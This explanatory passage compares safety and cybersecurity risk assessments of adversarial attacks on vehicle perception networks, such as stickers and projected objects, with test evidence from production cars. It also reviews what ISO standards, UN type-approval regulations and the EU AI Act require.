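Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) comes from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. Engineers rate how feasible an attack is instead of rating exposure, and they can base the rating on the time, expertise, product knowledge, access and equipment the attack requires. An easy attack may never happen if nobody has a reason to carry it out, so feasibility does not measure frequency. Feasibility can also rise suddenly when somebody publishes a working adversarial pattern.

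Because of this division, engineers can easily treat one weakness as two unrelated problems. For example, a security team might filter out optimised patches while a safety team trains the detector on pictures of muddy signs.

### A joint assessment, checked against tests on cars

Pavlitska and colleagues propose combining HARA and TARA. Both analyses start from the same description of the perception system and examine the same limitations of the network, including its lack of robustness. HARA then leads to safety goals, and TARA leads to decisions on how to treat each threat. The table compares three threat ratings from the paper with the evidence from production cars.

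| Threat | Feasibility, with their reason | Risk | Evidence from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: needs physical proximity | High | No direct test. In the closest one, 2 of 30 combinations hid a traffic sign |
| An object that makes no sense in the scene causes a wrong driving decision | Low: detectable if monitored | Medium | A Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian, and another stopped for a stop sign in a half-second video clip |
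| Manipulated images enter the training data | High: easy injection | High | None of the tests tried this |

The first two feasibility ratings seem reversed for an outsider attacking a closed product. Getting close enough to place a sticker is easy, but designing one that fools an unknown network during the whole approach is hard, and physical proximity does not help with that. False objects needed no optimised pattern. The justification "detectable if monitored" also assumes a check that did not prevent the braking in those tests.

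However, the tested cars had driver-assistance systems, while Pavlitska and colleagues assume at least Level 3 automation, where a car may have more sensors and better checks. An insider with white-box access could also hide an object much more easily. The evidence supports stating what the attacker knows and, for each product, rating attacks that hide objects separately from attacks that make false ones appear.

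Pavlitska and colleagues' controllability ratings are harder to compare. For false obstacles, they assume that a driver may regain control, but for adversarial inputs, which they rate worst, they assume a vehicle with no driver. Some of the difference between the two ratings therefore comes from the vehicle rather than the weakness being rated. They acknowledge that they assigned the risk levels by their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts.

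### What the standards require

Several standards bear on adversarial inputs, but they mostly require a process and a justified argument instead of a particular score.

| Document | Subject | Relevance to adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | None directly, since a network can be fooled without a fault |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functional insufficiencies | Lists lack of robustness as a cause, but excludes cybersecurity threats |
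| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Covers lack of robustness and recommends redundancy, robustness tests and data augmentation |
| UL 4600 | Safety of autonomous products, a US standard | Names adversarial vulnerabilities and requires rigorous justification of safety claims |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity of road vehicles | Requires an analysis of threats, which can include altered signs |

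The entries for ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 follow the comparison by Pavlitska and colleagues, who conclude that none of the standards fully covers the limitations of neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800 is closest to the 2017 argument because it deals with learned functions in vehicles. Abrecht and colleagues say that the idea of safety concerns helped to inspire ISO/PAS 8800.

ISO 21448 also affects what engineers do after they find a failure. According to Abrecht and colleagues, manufacturers have to show that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and monitor vehicles in the field for new risks. An adversarial test can turn an unknown scenario into a known one, for example by revealing that a detector misses signs with a dark bar across the lettering. Engineers can then search fleet recordings for similar marks, which would show how often they occur, something the attack could not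 measure.

### Type approval and the EU AI Act

Standards are largely voluntary, but in Europe and many other countries manufacturers need type approval before they can sell a vehicle. UN Regulation No. 155 requires them to run a cybersecurity management system and assess the risks to each vehicle type. UN Regulation No. 157 requires them to show that an automated lane-keeping system is free of unreasonable safety risks. Neither regulation prescribes a test with adversarial examples. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has argued that vehicle testing procedures should account for AI-specific threats.

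Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, AI that serves as a safety component of a vehicle counts as high-risk if it needs third-party assessment under the type-approval rules. Only certain provisions of the Act apply directly to such systems.

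The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, lists the only articles of the AI Act that apply to products in Section B of Annex I, which include motor vehicles. These are Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112, plus Articles 57 to 59 under certain conditions. Article 15 is not among them, so it places no direct duty on a car manufacturer to protect a sign detector against adversarial examples.

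It can still affect vehicles indirectly. The European Commission's *Article 109* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, confirms that the Act adds a paragraph to Article 11 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the main regulation on general vehicle safety. Under this paragraph, when the Commission adopts detailed rules for AI safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes Article 15, "shall be taken into account". The wording is from *EU AI Act*, an unofficial online copy of the law.

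The Commission therefore has to consider robustness against adversarial examples when it writes such rules, but it does not have to copy Article 15 into them. A manufacturer would need to pass an adversarial test for type approval only if the Commission or the UN regulations introduced one. Its drafters would have to choose the permitted changes, the attacks and the pass mark, and explain how the pass mark relates to risk on the road.
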